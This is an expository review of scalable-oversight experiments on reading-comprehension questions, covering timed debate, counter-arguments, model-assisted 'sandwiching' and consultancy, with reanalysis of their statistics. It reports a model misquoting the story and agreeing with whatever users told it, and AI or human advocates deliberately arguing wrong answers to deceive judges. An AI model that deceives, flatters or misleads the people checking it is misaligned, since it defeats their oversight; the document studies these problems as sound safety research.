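Samuel Bowman, one of the paper's co-authors, put more weight on the lack of time in his online post *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022). He wrote that single-turn debate would need an extremely careful judge, "which we don't quite have, given the time constraint". He could be right even though the paper found that the limit hardly mattered, because going from 60 to 120 seconds may not be enough to make a hurried judge careful.

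More time with the arguments might also do little to help if debaters can't identify the evidence for their answers. Beth Barnes, who had run debates about a short story, replied to Bowman that people often can't say which details of a text gave them the impression that it implies something. A debater then can't quote those details, and the judge can't find them by studying the argument for longer. The question about Si Pond's humility may partly have this problem.

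Judges can still form their own impression if they have time to read the story. Bowman pointed out in the same discussion that QuALITY's untimed readers were right about 90% of the time. Accuracy must therefore rise at some point beyond two minutes, even if it was flat between 60 and 120 seconds.

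## Two-turn debate with a five-minute limit

In October 2022, Parrish and colleagues published a follow-up in which judges had five minutes per judgment and saw a reply to each argument. They reused arguments and snippets from the single-turn study and hired new writers for the replies, because they thought debate might help by having each side expose the other's weaknesses. Judges now had time to read all of this material and still spend several minutes on the story, but they were no more accurate with arguments than without them.

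### How writers answered the arguments

Fourteen applicants from Upwork each wrote 15 trial counter-arguments about one story. Two graders scored each counter-argument on how convincing it was, how useful its snippets were and how clearly it addressed the original argument. Parrish and colleagues hired the best 10 applicants, or 12 according to the paper's appendix. For each question, a writer saw both options with their arguments and snippets, replied to one of the arguments, and could add new snippets.

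Writers defending a correct option earned 20 cents for each judge who chose it, while those defending a wrong option earned 75 cents for each judge who chose it or abstained. Parrish and colleagues based these bonuses on answers that pilot judges gave after seeing the story, so the judges had some chance to check misleading replies against it.

One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship carrying a group of people away. In both options the ship wants to deliver them unharmed, to its master in the correct option and to bounty hunters in the wrong one. The argument for the wrong option is that the ship has several masters who want their captives unharmed, as bounty hunters typically would. The reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it includes a snippet in which the ship assures the passengers that its masters only want to question and examine them. The reply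 to the argument for the correct option is that it deceptively leaves out the masters' ill intent.

The snippet about examining the passengers is useful evidence, and neither of the original arguments included it. However, the argument for the correct option had already pointed out that nobody in the story mentions bounty hunters. A judge with the story on screen could check that claim in a few seconds by searching for "bounty", even without the replies.

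### Choosing the judges and the limit

The judges were also freelancers from Upwork. The 144 applicants wrote two short pieces, one about whether logic or evidence is more helpful in assessing an argument and the other a persuasive story about a favourite fruit. Parrish and colleagues rated 56 applicants as strong based on this writing and hired 32 of them, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors.

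All 32 judges took part in the pilot that the five-minute limit was based on. They judged each question three times, first with either the snippets alone or the snippets and arguments, then after seeing the counter-arguments or the snippets that went with them, and finally with the story. Parrish and colleagues then kept the 16 judges who had done best on the third judgment. This selected people who were good at answering with the story in front of them, who may need arguments less than other judges.

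The selected judges' times in the pilot varied widely.

| Judgment in the pilot | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, without the story | 49 seconds | 73 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Second, after the counter-arguments | 35 seconds | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Third, with the story | 54 seconds | 117 seconds | 195 seconds |

The third quartiles for the first and third judgments add up to 296 seconds, or roughly five minutes, but three quarters of judges would not necessarily finish both tasks in that time. About a quarter of the totals would exceed 296 seconds if the judgments that took longest without the story also took longest with it, and probably slightly fewer would if the two times were unrelated.

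In the main experiment, judges had the story from the start and could check snippets in context while reading them, which would save some time. They also made only two judgments, one with the original arguments and one with the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes for each. Ten minutes is enough to read about half of a 5,000-word story at 260 words a minute. The limit was probably generous for most judgments, as Parrish and colleagues intended.

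The paper does not report how long judges took in the main experiment. It also omits the pilot judges' accuracy before and after they saw the story, which would have shown how much a few minutes with the story helped people who had already read the assistance provided.

### Paying judges to admit doubt

Judges answered with a seven-position slider instead of choosing an option outright. It had three levels of confidence for each option and a middle position for abstaining. Parrish and colleagues wanted to know whether arguments would at least help judges recognise when they were unsure, which matters when a wrong answer has serious consequences. They used two sets of bonuses, the second of which gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain.

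| Position of the slider | Weaker incentive: right | Weaker incentive: wrong | Stronger incentive: right | Stronger incentive: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly confident | +30 cents | −5 cents | +35 cents | −17 cents |
| Moderately confident | +45 cents | −30 cents | +40 cents | −33 cents |
| Completely confident | +60 cents | −60 cents | +45 cents | −55 cents |

Abstaining earned 15 cents under the weaker incentive and 20 cents under the stronger one. Under the weaker incentive, a judge who chooses "slightly confident" and has a probability p of being right earns an average of 30p − 5(1 − p) cents, which equals the 15 cents for abstaining when p is 57%. The same calculation for the stronger incentive gives 71%. Parrish and colleagues calculated expected earnings in steps of five percentage points and give the thresholds as 60% and 75%.

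Parrish and colleagues introduced the stronger incentive because judges had been more confident than expected. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought they were supposed to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. When the researchers changed the bonuses, they told judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong and that they would not lose the work for abstaining often. Because the stronger incentive always came later, its effects are hard to separate from those of practice.

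These bonuses also gave judges more reason to take their time than those in the single-turn study, where raising accuracy by 5 percentage points was worth 2 cents per question. Here, for a judge who always chose complete confidence, the same improvement was worth 6 cents per judgment under the weaker incentive and 5 cents under the stronger one.

### Accuracy with and without arguments

Every judge saw snippets, which had already proved useful in the single-turn study, so this experiment compared judgments with and without arguments. The last column excludes abstentions.

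| Incentive and judgment | Help | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, first | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| Weaker, first | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Weaker, second | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Weaker, second | Snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Stronger, first | Snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
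| Stronger, first | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Stronger, second | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Stronger, second | Snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

Under the weaker incentive, judges who answered were about 3 percentage points less accurate with arguments. Under the stronger one, there was almost no difference. Leaving out abstentions does not appear to hide a benefit for judges who would otherwise be undecided. Judges abstained more often with arguments under the stronger incentive, and if those who abstained had guessed instead, accuracy would have been lower with arguments in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.9 points.

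The counter-arguments made little difference either. Under the weaker incentive, the share of correct answers fell from 72.8% to 72.2% after judges read them. Under the stronger incentive, it rose by 4.1 points, but it also rose by 3.4 points when judges saw no arguments, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as the new snippets or another five minutes with the story.

Under the stronger incentive, right answers rose by as much as abstentions fell, and the share of wrong answers did not change. This was true both with and without arguments. It could mean that extra time or evidence helps judges who know they are unsure and have been paid to say so. But there was no such gain under the weaker incentive, when fewer judges had abstained in the first place, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the extra time from that of the extra snippets.

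Under the weaker incentive, judges with arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right than judges without them. Under the stronger incentive, judges with arguments were slightly less likely to be either confidently right or confidently wrong.

Parrish and colleagues tested these differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's results across conditions. The three factors were whether judges saw arguments, whether it was their first or second judgment, and which incentive they had. When they excluded abstentions, no factor significantly affected accuracy, and no factor's effect depended significantly on another. When they analysed the full confidence scale instead, only the incentive had a significant effect (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01).

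### How large a benefit could 13 judges reveal?

When a factor has two levels, the second number after F in this kind of analysis is the number of judges minus one, so the analysis seems to include 13 of the 16 judges, presumably those with answers in every condition. Each made many judgments, but 13 people are a small sample for estimating how much arguments help judges in general.

For the effect of arguments, the test amounts to taking each judge's accuracy with arguments minus their accuracy without, and asking whether the average difference D is far enough from zero. If the differences have a standard deviation of s across n judges, the test statistic is

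t = D / (s / √n),

and F is the square of t. With 13 judges, t must be above 2.18 or below −2.18 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the average difference must be larger than about 0.6s. The true difference would have to be about 0.85s for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Parrish and colleagues do not report s or the number of questions each judge answered, so expressing this difference in percentage points requires an assumption. If each judge answered 100 questions with arguments and 100 without, and got 80% right, chance alone would make s about 5.7 points, and the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 5 points. If arguments also helped some judges more than others, with a standard deviation of 5 points, s would be about 7.5 points, and the benefit would have to be more than 6 points for the same chance of detection.

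A benefit of 3 points would still be worth having, but the experiment would probably have missed it. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculates that when every participant completes both conditions, researchers need over 50 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. If s is 7.5 points, that difference is 3 points, so detecting it would take about four times as many judges as the experiment had. More questions per judge would also help by reducing the part of s that comes from chance.

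The results are more informative than this calculation alone suggests, because judges who answered were less accurate with arguments, by an average of 1.7 points over the four comparisons in the table. Under the same assumptions, a 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 5 or 6 points to a gain of 2 or 3. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a benefit of 5 points is unlikely unless the judges differed much more than assumed here.

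Parrish and colleagues conclude that debate is "potentially harmful to human accuracy", especially when judges have little incentive to abstain. The word "potentially" makes this hard to dispute, but the evidence for harm is weak. The drop in accuracy under the weaker incentive was not significant. Showing that arguments do more harm when less is at stake would require a significant interaction between arguments and incentives, and there was none. The judges also had more practice by the time the incentive became stronger.

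The single-turn study gives some support to the idea of slight harm, since its judges were also less accurate when they saw arguments as well as snippets. But the two studies are not independent, because the second reused arguments from the first. If those arguments were unusually misleading, or unusually unhelpful when honest, that would have affected both results.

### Questions open to interpretation

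Parrish and colleagues checked whether poor writing could explain the results by having two people rate every argument and counter-argument about four randomly chosen stories. A score of 10 meant the rater could not think of a better argument for that option. Arguments for correct options averaged 7.5 and those for wrong options 7.2. Counter-arguments averaged 7.9 when they supported the correct option and 7.1 when they supported the wrong one.

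These scores suggest that the writers did a reasonable job, but they don't measure how convincing the arguments were. A weak case for a wrong option could score highly if no better case existed. The raters also found that 90% of counter-arguments for correct options, and 85% of those for wrong ones, clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer.

The raters noticed two kinds of question. Some had one clearly right answer and one false one. On these, writers defending the right answer could rely on facts from the story, while their opponents took facts out of context or lied. Other questions called for interpretation, such as those about a story's mood. The two sides were more evenly matched on these, and several raters thought the answer was debatable. Both options could be right, although one was better or more complete.

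Parrish and colleagues suspect that questions of interpretation make reading comprehension an especially hard test for debate. More time may not help much, because people can read the same passage carefully and still disagree about its mood. Parrish and colleagues do not report how common such questions were. If they made up a fifth of the total and arguments had no effect on them, a 5-point benefit on the rest would appear as a 4-point benefit overall. Questions of interpretation could therefore hide a small benefit but not a large one, unless arguments substantially reduced judges' accuracy on them.

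### What else changed between the two studies

The two-turn study cannot isolate the effect of a longer limit, because Parrish and colleagues changed much else at the same time.

| | Single-turn study | Two-turn study |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 seconds, plus 30 to choose | Five minutes for each of two judgments |
| Judges | 194 people who passed a short reading test | 16 people, the better half of 32 in a pilot |
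| Recruitment | Mechanical Turk | Upwork, with written applications |
| Response | One of two options | A seven-point slider with an option to abstain |
| Bonus | 40 cents if right, nothing if wrong | Up to 60 cents if right, a deduction if wrong |
| Replies | None | One counter-argument against each side |
| Passage-only condition | Yes | No |

The first judgment in the two-turn study is the closest to a repeat of the single-turn study, because judges had not yet seen any counter-arguments. They had more than three times as long as the single-turn judges, were better paid for accuracy and had done well in a pilot, yet arguments still brought no visible gain. This makes it less likely that the single-turn judges failed to benefit simply because they were rushed.

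But judges with five minutes may have needed the arguments less, especially since Parrish and colleagues had selected judges who did well with the story. So comparing the studies can't show that arguments are equally useless at both limits for the same reason.

Michael and colleagues suggest a related explanation for both null results, that judges may have paid little attention to the arguments because they could learn more by skimming the story. They say that judges in both studies had 90 seconds, but those in the two-turn study had five minutes per judgment. The longer limit strengthens their explanation for that study, since judges could learn much more from the story in that time.

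Both debates were also short, and a more recent experiment suggests that a longer exchange can help people on a different kind of task. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates between two copies of a language model about little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns for each side. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, while consulting a single advocate did not improve accuracy. These judges had no story to search, and the study compared their answers with their own earlier beliefs instead of with answers based on selected quotations. The result is encouraging for debate, but it does not show that three turns would further help someone who already has snippets and five minutes with the text.

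## Answering with a model's help in five minutes

The judges in the two-turn study had five minutes per judgment and gained nothing from arguments, but they already had snippets from the story. A month later, in November 2022, Bowman and colleagues published an experiment with the same time limit that compared people who had no help with people who could question a language model. Accuracy on QuALITY was 48.6% without the model and 76.8% with it, a much larger gain than any other kind of help produced in the timed studies.

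### How the experiment worked

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for the QuALITY questions and another five for a set of exam questions. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The QuALITY questions were a random sample, so they included both easy and hard ones, and each kept all four answer options.

The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, the numbers a language model learns in training. Each conversation opened with the full text of the story, but participants had to enter the question themselves. They could also scroll through the story and search it. A reset button cleared the earlier exchanges from the model's input but left them on the participant's screen.

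The timer started when a participant opened the task. When time ran out, the page submitted whichever answer the participant had selected. Participants received instructions not to read the story from start to finish, and a warning that the model would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right if they simply asked it for the answer.

Participants saw the correct answer after each question because Bowman and colleagues wanted them to learn which ways of using the model worked. In real oversight, nobody would have the answers to show them. The feedback seems to have had little effect on accuracy, which rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

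Because everyone did the assisted questions first, practice would have favoured the unaided condition and made the model look less useful. Fatigue, or losing a model they had come to rely on, could have had the opposite effect.

### Accuracy with and without the model

Bowman and colleagues left one unusually accurate participant out of these results. The figures for a single participant are averages over the other four.

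| Who answered | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One participant without help | 48.6% | 31% |
| Vote of four participants without help | 50.0% | 33% |
| The model, asked directly | 59.2% | 46% |
| The model, with its best prompting | 66.9% | 56% |
| One participant with the model | 76.8% | 69% |
| Vote of four participants with the model | 86.0% | 81% |
| Vote of three untimed readers | 93.5% | 91% |

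The best prompting method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times. A scoring model trained on people's preferences picked the best attempt, and the assistant then chose an answer based on that attempt.

The gain of 28 points is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, even though the experiment was small, with four people and 100 questions per condition. If all 400 judgments in each condition were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 3.3 points. If the four participants always got the same questions right and wrong, there would effectively be only 100 judgments per condition, and the standard error would be 6.5 points, still less than a quarter of the gain.

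The participants' lead over the model is less certain. They scored 10 points higher than the model did with its best prompting, with a standard error of 2 to 4 points on the same assumptions. But all four scored above 71% with the model's help, so each did better than the model alone. They could not have done this by copying its answers, so they must have caught some of its mistakes.

The unaided score is surprisingly low. Bowman and colleagues' participants had five minutes but did no better than the average for crowdworkers in QuALITY's timed check, who had at most 45 seconds. Those crowdworkers got 48.2% right on average, and 58.4% in the last round of data collection. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people and Bowman and colleagues' participants answered only a small sample of the questions. Still, if they had matched the last round of crowdworkers, the gain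 from the model would have been 18 points instead of 28.

One possible reason is that the unaided participants did not use all their time. Surge AI paid them by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Bowman and colleagues write that every one of them made a serious effort and sent several pages of comments, but do not report how long the participants took. If they often gave up and guessed, the unaided score understates what people can do in five minutes, so the gain overstates what the model adds.

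Voting raised participants' accuracy by 9 points with the model but by only 1 point without it. Bowman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the four participants gave to each option and chose the option with the highest product. If the participants had made their mistakes independently, even a simple majority vote, with ties broken at random, would have raised accuracy to about 62% without the model and 93% with it. The unaided participants must therefore have made many of the same mistakes, which makes sense because the question writers earned bonuses for misleading hurried readers. With the model, each participant had a separate conversation, and a mistake in one did not always appear in the others.

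The vote is also fairer to compare with the 93.5% for untimed readers, because that figure was a majority vote of three readers too. By that comparison, the model's help closed 36 of the 43.5 percentage points between people with five minutes and people who had read the whole text.

### How participants used the five minutes

Participants mostly used the model to find things in the story. One wrote that the most reliable strategy was to ask a question and then request a quotation that contained the answer. Others searched the story for a distinctive term from the model's reply, such as "Jupiter" or "radium gun". They could then check the reply against the passage.

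Participants also found it useful to build facts they had already confirmed into the next question. One recommended asking why a character named Maitland was not at the party instead of whether he was there. This kept the model from contradicting what the participant already knew, but it would be a bad idea if the participant were mistaken, because the model tended to agree with whatever people told it.

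Some of this approach came from the instructions, which suggested asking for quotations and searching the text to make sure they were real. Someone who had to work out a strategy while the timer was running might have done worse, at least at first.

The question about Dennis and the Jovian Chamber appears in one of two QuALITY dialogues that Bowman and colleagues selected at random. The participant wanted to know what the downside of the night had been and asked for a quotation. According to the model, the night distracted Dennis from his duties and allowed a space pirate named Koerber to escape. But the two paragraphs it quoted are about a letter from Dennis's girlfriend and a dancer at a pleasure palace, and neither mentions Koerber.

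The participant then asked about the details that distinguished the options. In one option, a Martian had mugged Dennis. When the participant asked whether anyone ever mugged him, the model's reply began with "Yes" but described a space battle with no mugging, so someone who read only the first word might have chosen wrongly. According to the model's answers to further questions, Dennis had lost his place on patrol and his girlfriend, and had never gone into rehab. The participant correctly chose the option in which his employer disciplined him and he lost his girlfriend.

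The model's six replies total about 530 words, which take two minutes to read at 260 words a minute. Reading the question and its options takes another 22 seconds. The participant typed about 65 words, which would take just over a minute and a half at 40 words a minute. That adds up to about four minutes, leaving one minute to wait for the replies and check anything in the story. The participant may have skimmed or typed faster, but a dialogue of this length would still have used most of the five minutes.

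With a 90-second limit, the same participant would have struggled to finish even one exchange, because reading the question, typing the first request and reading the reply would take about 105 seconds at these speeds. Unlike reading a page of ready-made snippets, conversing with a model takes time to set up.

Participants found the model less useful for questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, where it was more likely to make things up or rely on weak hints in the text. Searching the story works less well for these questions than for checking whether something happened, because no single passage settles what a story means. Raters in the two-turn debate study had also noticed that such questions were hard to settle by pointing to facts.

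### Exam questions without a time limit

The other five participants answered questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. They could not search the web, but they had no time limit.

| | QuALITY, five minutes | MMLU, no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Accuracy with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| The model, with its best prompting | 66.9% | 65.6% |
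| Turns per dialogue | 6.3 | 10.9 |
| Resets per dialogue | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Some participants with no time limit turned each of the four options into a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation each time so that one reply could not influence the next. If the model answered "true" for two options, they knew that at least one reply was wrong. Others asked for definitions and background facts before showing the model the question, which helped them avoid being swayed by a wrong answer.

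The QuALITY participants reset the model only about once in every ten dialogues, although their instructions recommended doing so several times in a conversation because the model was reluctant to contradict its earlier mistakes. Bowman and colleagues think that the time limit explains much of the difference in turns and resets. The estimate for the Jovian Chamber dialogue supports this explanation, since a participant who had already spent four minutes on six questions would have had little time to start a new conversation for each option.

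But the two tasks also differed in other ways that would affect strategy. QuALITY participants could check a reply by searching the story, while MMLU participants had no text to search. Asking the same thing again after a reset was one of the few checks MMLU participants had, so they would probably have done it more than QuALITY participants even with the same amount of time. The groups were also made up of different people, and with four in each, one person's habits could noticeably move the averages.

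To isolate the effect of the time limit, researchers would have to vary it on the same task, for example by giving participants either five or fifteen minutes with each QuALITY story. If resets became common at fifteen minutes, the shorter limit would probably be why they were absent at five.

Accuracy rose by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, or by 24 and 38 points after correcting for guessing, even though the MMLU conversations were longer. Part of the reason is that the time limit held down the unaided QuALITY score. Someone with an hour could have read the story and needed little help, but someone who hasn't studied property law will still struggle with a question about it after an hour of thinking.

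### Did participants know when they were right?

Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a scale of 25%, 42%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Their average confidence on QuALITY rose from 38% without the model to 75% with it. Their accuracy was about 11 percentage points higher than their confidence without the model, but with it their confidence almost matched their accuracy of 76.8%.

Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so Bowman and colleagues also calculated a calibration error. At each step of the scale, they took the difference between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. For instance, if 39% of the answers at the 42% step were right, the error at that step was 3 points. They then averaged the five errors. On QuALITY, the model's help reduced the calibration error from 17 to 7.

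On MMLU, it instead raised the error from 6 to 12. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, somewhat above the 75.4% of answers that were right. The difference between the tasks would make sense if checking the model's replies against a text keeps people from trusting them too much. In one MMLU dialogue, a participant asked which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The model rejected the correct option, authoritarian leadership, and claimed in confident detail that it had been the least effective. The participant couldn't check this and chose the wrong answer. However, two tasks with four people each are weak evidence for a general rule.

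Even on QuALITY, the participants' combined vote was sometimes confidently wrong. It reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 89 of the 100 questions, but only 88% of those answers were correct. About 11 were wrong, when only about one error would be expected at 99% confidence.

How the answers were combined explains some of this. If two people each choose the same option with 80% confidence, multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives that option 98%. This is reasonable if their evidence is independent. But all four participants had questioned the same model about the same story, so a passage that the model misread could mislead several of them.

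### The participant who scored 89% without help

In the unaided condition, one of the five QuALITY participants got 89% of the questions right in five minutes or less, while the others averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues excluded this person, along with an MMLU participant who scored 84% unaided. Both had done better than the model at its best. Sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can provide, and these two apparently did not. Bowman and colleagues could not completely rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that one was exceptionally good at speed-reading and the other at trivia.

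With the fast reader included, the unaided average is (4 × 48.6 + 89) / 5, or about 57%. Bowman and colleagues do not report this person's score with the model. If it was also 89%, the five-person average with the model would be about 79%, and the gain would fall from 28 points to just under 23. Even with a perfect score, the gain would be only about 25 points.

The 57% average describes none of the five participants well, because four scored far below it and one far above. Five minutes was too short for the four to answer reliably, so they needed a lot of help. The fifth needed almost none, because five minutes was long enough to come close to the accuracy of people who had read the whole text.

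The fifth participant could have answered the questions without reading whole stories. Reading 5,000 words in five minutes would take 1,000 words a minute, about three times the top of Brysbaert's normal range for fiction, which is 320. At 320 words a minute, someone can read 1,600 words in five minutes, about a third of the story. QuALITY's untimed workers thought that even most of the hard questions required reading less than a third. Someone reading at that speed who always found the right place could in principle answer most of the questions, so the fifth participant's advantage may have been in searching as much as in reading.

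One fast reader among five participants is statistically compatible with such people making up anywhere from less than 1% to about 70% of those Surge AI might have hired. Their share greatly affects how useful help appears to be. The judges in the two-turn debate study had the same time limit, and Parrish and colleagues had selected them for doing well with the story on screen. Some of them may have been more like the fast reader than like the four participants who stayed in Bowman and colleagues' results.

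Excluding the fast reader was reasonable for a test of whether a model can help people who need help. But the 28-point gain therefore applies only to people who cannot manage in five minutes without help, not to everyone who might have to judge an answer under that limit.

### A single time limit and an honest model

Bowman and colleagues gave every QuALITY participant five minutes, so their experiment cannot show how the gain from the model's help depends on time. The gain probably rises and then falls between one minute, when participants could barely have used the model, and half an hour, when many could have read the story. Five minutes was enough for people to benefit from a conversation with the model, at least when they had instructions on how to conduct it.

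The model also was not set up to mislead anyone. It made frequent mistakes, but many were easy to notice, such as a quotation unrelated to the claim it was meant to support. A model defending a wrong answer could choose real quotations that seemed to fit. Searching the story would confirm that the quotations were real, and a participant with only a minute to check might stop there.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment on scientific and technological developments, people were right 51.25% of the time before consulting a single advocate for one answer and 48.75% afterwards. They had no story to check, so the comparison with QuALITY is loose. Still, people might not gain 28 points from a model whose task was to persuade them.

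### Current models on QuALITY

The model in Bowman and colleagues' experiment had an accuracy between 59% and 67%, which suited the design because it was above that of hurried people and well below that of careful readers. Models have since become much better at the task. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the whole text and tested it on the 2,086 questions in QuALITY's development set. The November 2024 version got 91.2% right.

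GPT-4o also does well when it sees only part of the story. In *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries*, Jayraj, Goyal and Goyal (2026) tested programs that select the passages most relevant to a question and pass them to a language model. With 2,000 tokens of selected passages, a little over a third of an average text, GPT-4o answered 86.4% of the same development questions correctly. The smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 76.7%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues' participants scored with their model. *PEEK* (2026) ruled out QuALITY as a test of its method, partly because even small models score above 70% on it.

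Some of this accuracy could come from memory, because the questions and answers in the development set have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. But memory cannot account for most of GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. Jayraj and colleagues found that it fell to about 60% when the model was given only 256 tokens of each text. If the model had memorised the answers, shortening the texts would have lowered its accuracy less.

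GPT-4o falls between timed and untimed readers, but its difference from untimed readers may not be real. Pang and colleagues estimated the 93.5% for untimed readers from 367 questions, and the gap of 2.3 points has a standard error of about 1.4. The choice of stories adds further uncertainty. On the first 20 texts in the development set, GPT-4o scored 93.0% in Jayraj and colleagues' test, almost 7 points more than on the full set. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones given the whole story would probably do at least as well.

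QuALITY therefore no longer works for sandwiching with a strong, honest model. Someone with five minutes could copy GPT-4o's answers and expect to get about 91% right, more than the four participants got in 2022 by voting. Checking the answers against the story could add at most a few points, and people who overruled the model too often would do worse than those who trusted it. Repeating the experiment with such a model would mainly measure how willing people are to accept its answers.

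Researchers who want a real gap in ability between judge and model can use harder questions. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that keeping material from a judge is a poor substitute for such a gap, since a judge who has all the material can still fall for a lie that is too sophisticated to follow. They used expert-level exam questions, with weaker language models in place of human judges. Much the same objection applies to a time limit, which keeps most of the story from people who could understand it. Long stories can still be useful for studying dishonest help, because researchers can assign a strong model the wrong answer and see whether the judge notices.

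## Debate and consultancy when judges could not read the story

None of the timed studies of 2022 tested consultancy, in which a single advocate may be defending a wrong answer, so they cannot show how judges handle it under time pressure. In November 2023, Michael and colleagues published a comparison of consultancy with debate, which has two advocates, but their judges could not read the story and had no time limit. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

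Judges who wanted to know more about the story had to ask the debaters. Michael and colleagues let judges ask for as many rounds as they wanted, but deducted a few points for each round.

### How a session worked

The questions came from QuALITY-HARD and all concerned science fiction stories. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context, since a debater could settle an easier question with one quotation. Judges chose between the correct answer and the wrong option that untimed readers had most often named as the best distractor.

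Nineteen people, all employed by New York University at the time, served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of experience in Jewish legal reasoning. No one judged more than one question about the same story.

The judge began each session by reading the question and giving a probability for each answer. In 91% of debates, the judge put both answers between 45% and 55%, as expected for questions about unfamiliar fiction. The two debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and took turns after that. Between rounds, the judge gave new probabilities and could ask questions, request a longer quotation or tell the debaters what still needed proof.

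Each debater had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted quotations so the judge knew they were word for word from the story. Together, two debaters could quote at most 1.8% of an average story per round. A consultant had twice the space of a single debater, so debate and consultancy allowed the same amount of text per round.

Participants could log in and take their turns whenever they liked, although Michael and colleagues also set aside regular times each week. In one transcript the judge admits missing something and explains, "not sure where I was mentally last week". The time between two turns is therefore a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading, so the researchers measured effort in rounds and characters. They also showed the judge both debaters' statements together, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and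 the delay would have been a clue.

That transcript is about *The Cool War*, a story in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The question is why he sold them. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The debater defending the wrong answer had a good quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States.

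After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer. In the next two rounds, the debater for the correct answer explained that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans and later left it in a stolen car, where the authorities would find it. The judge moved to 60% on the correct answer and then to 99%. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant argued for the wrong answer with the same quotation, no opponent was there to bring up the invoice, and the judge chose the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts to illustrate the advantage of debate, so the transcripts do not show how often debate works this way.

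### Accuracy and length

Michael and colleagues also ran both formats with OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. People judged every session.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Corrected for guessing | 68% | 48% | 56% | 60% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
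| New quotations per round | 362 characters | 402 characters | 127 characters | 169 characters |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

Even careful readers of the whole story would not have scored 100%, because some official answers are debatable. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of the answers to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%, or 85% after correcting for guessing.

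Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. With an even split between honest and dishonest consultants, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. Consultancy therefore failed mostly when the consultant was dishonest. In 52% of mistaken consultancy judgments, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Participants recommended asking the consultant to extend particular quotations or to show passages from parts of the story not yet discussed. Judges in consultancies have to draw out this evidence themselves, whereas in a debate the opponent has a strong incentive to supply it.

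Michael and colleagues say debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds, but debaters filled more of their space in each round. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,560 characters of expert text per debate and 4,020 per consultancy, so debates were 89% as long by this measure. At six characters to a word and 260 words a minute, an average debate takes 2.3 minutes to read and an average consultancy 2.6. Debate saved the judge little reading, but it saved more than one round of deciding what to ask and waiting for a reply.

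### The price of another round

Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they answered, so their pay gave them no reason to hurry. Michael and colleagues motivated them with a leaderboard. A judge who chose to continue t times, and finally gave the correct answer a probability of p, scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

The first term is 0 for a judge who is certain and right, −1 for one who stays at 50%, and −4.3 for one who gives the correct answer only 5%. Judges score best on average by reporting what they believe. The second term penalizes effort. Without it, a judge could keep a debate going until the debaters had revealed the entire story, whereas Michael and colleagues wanted to know what debate can do when a judge's time and attention are limited.

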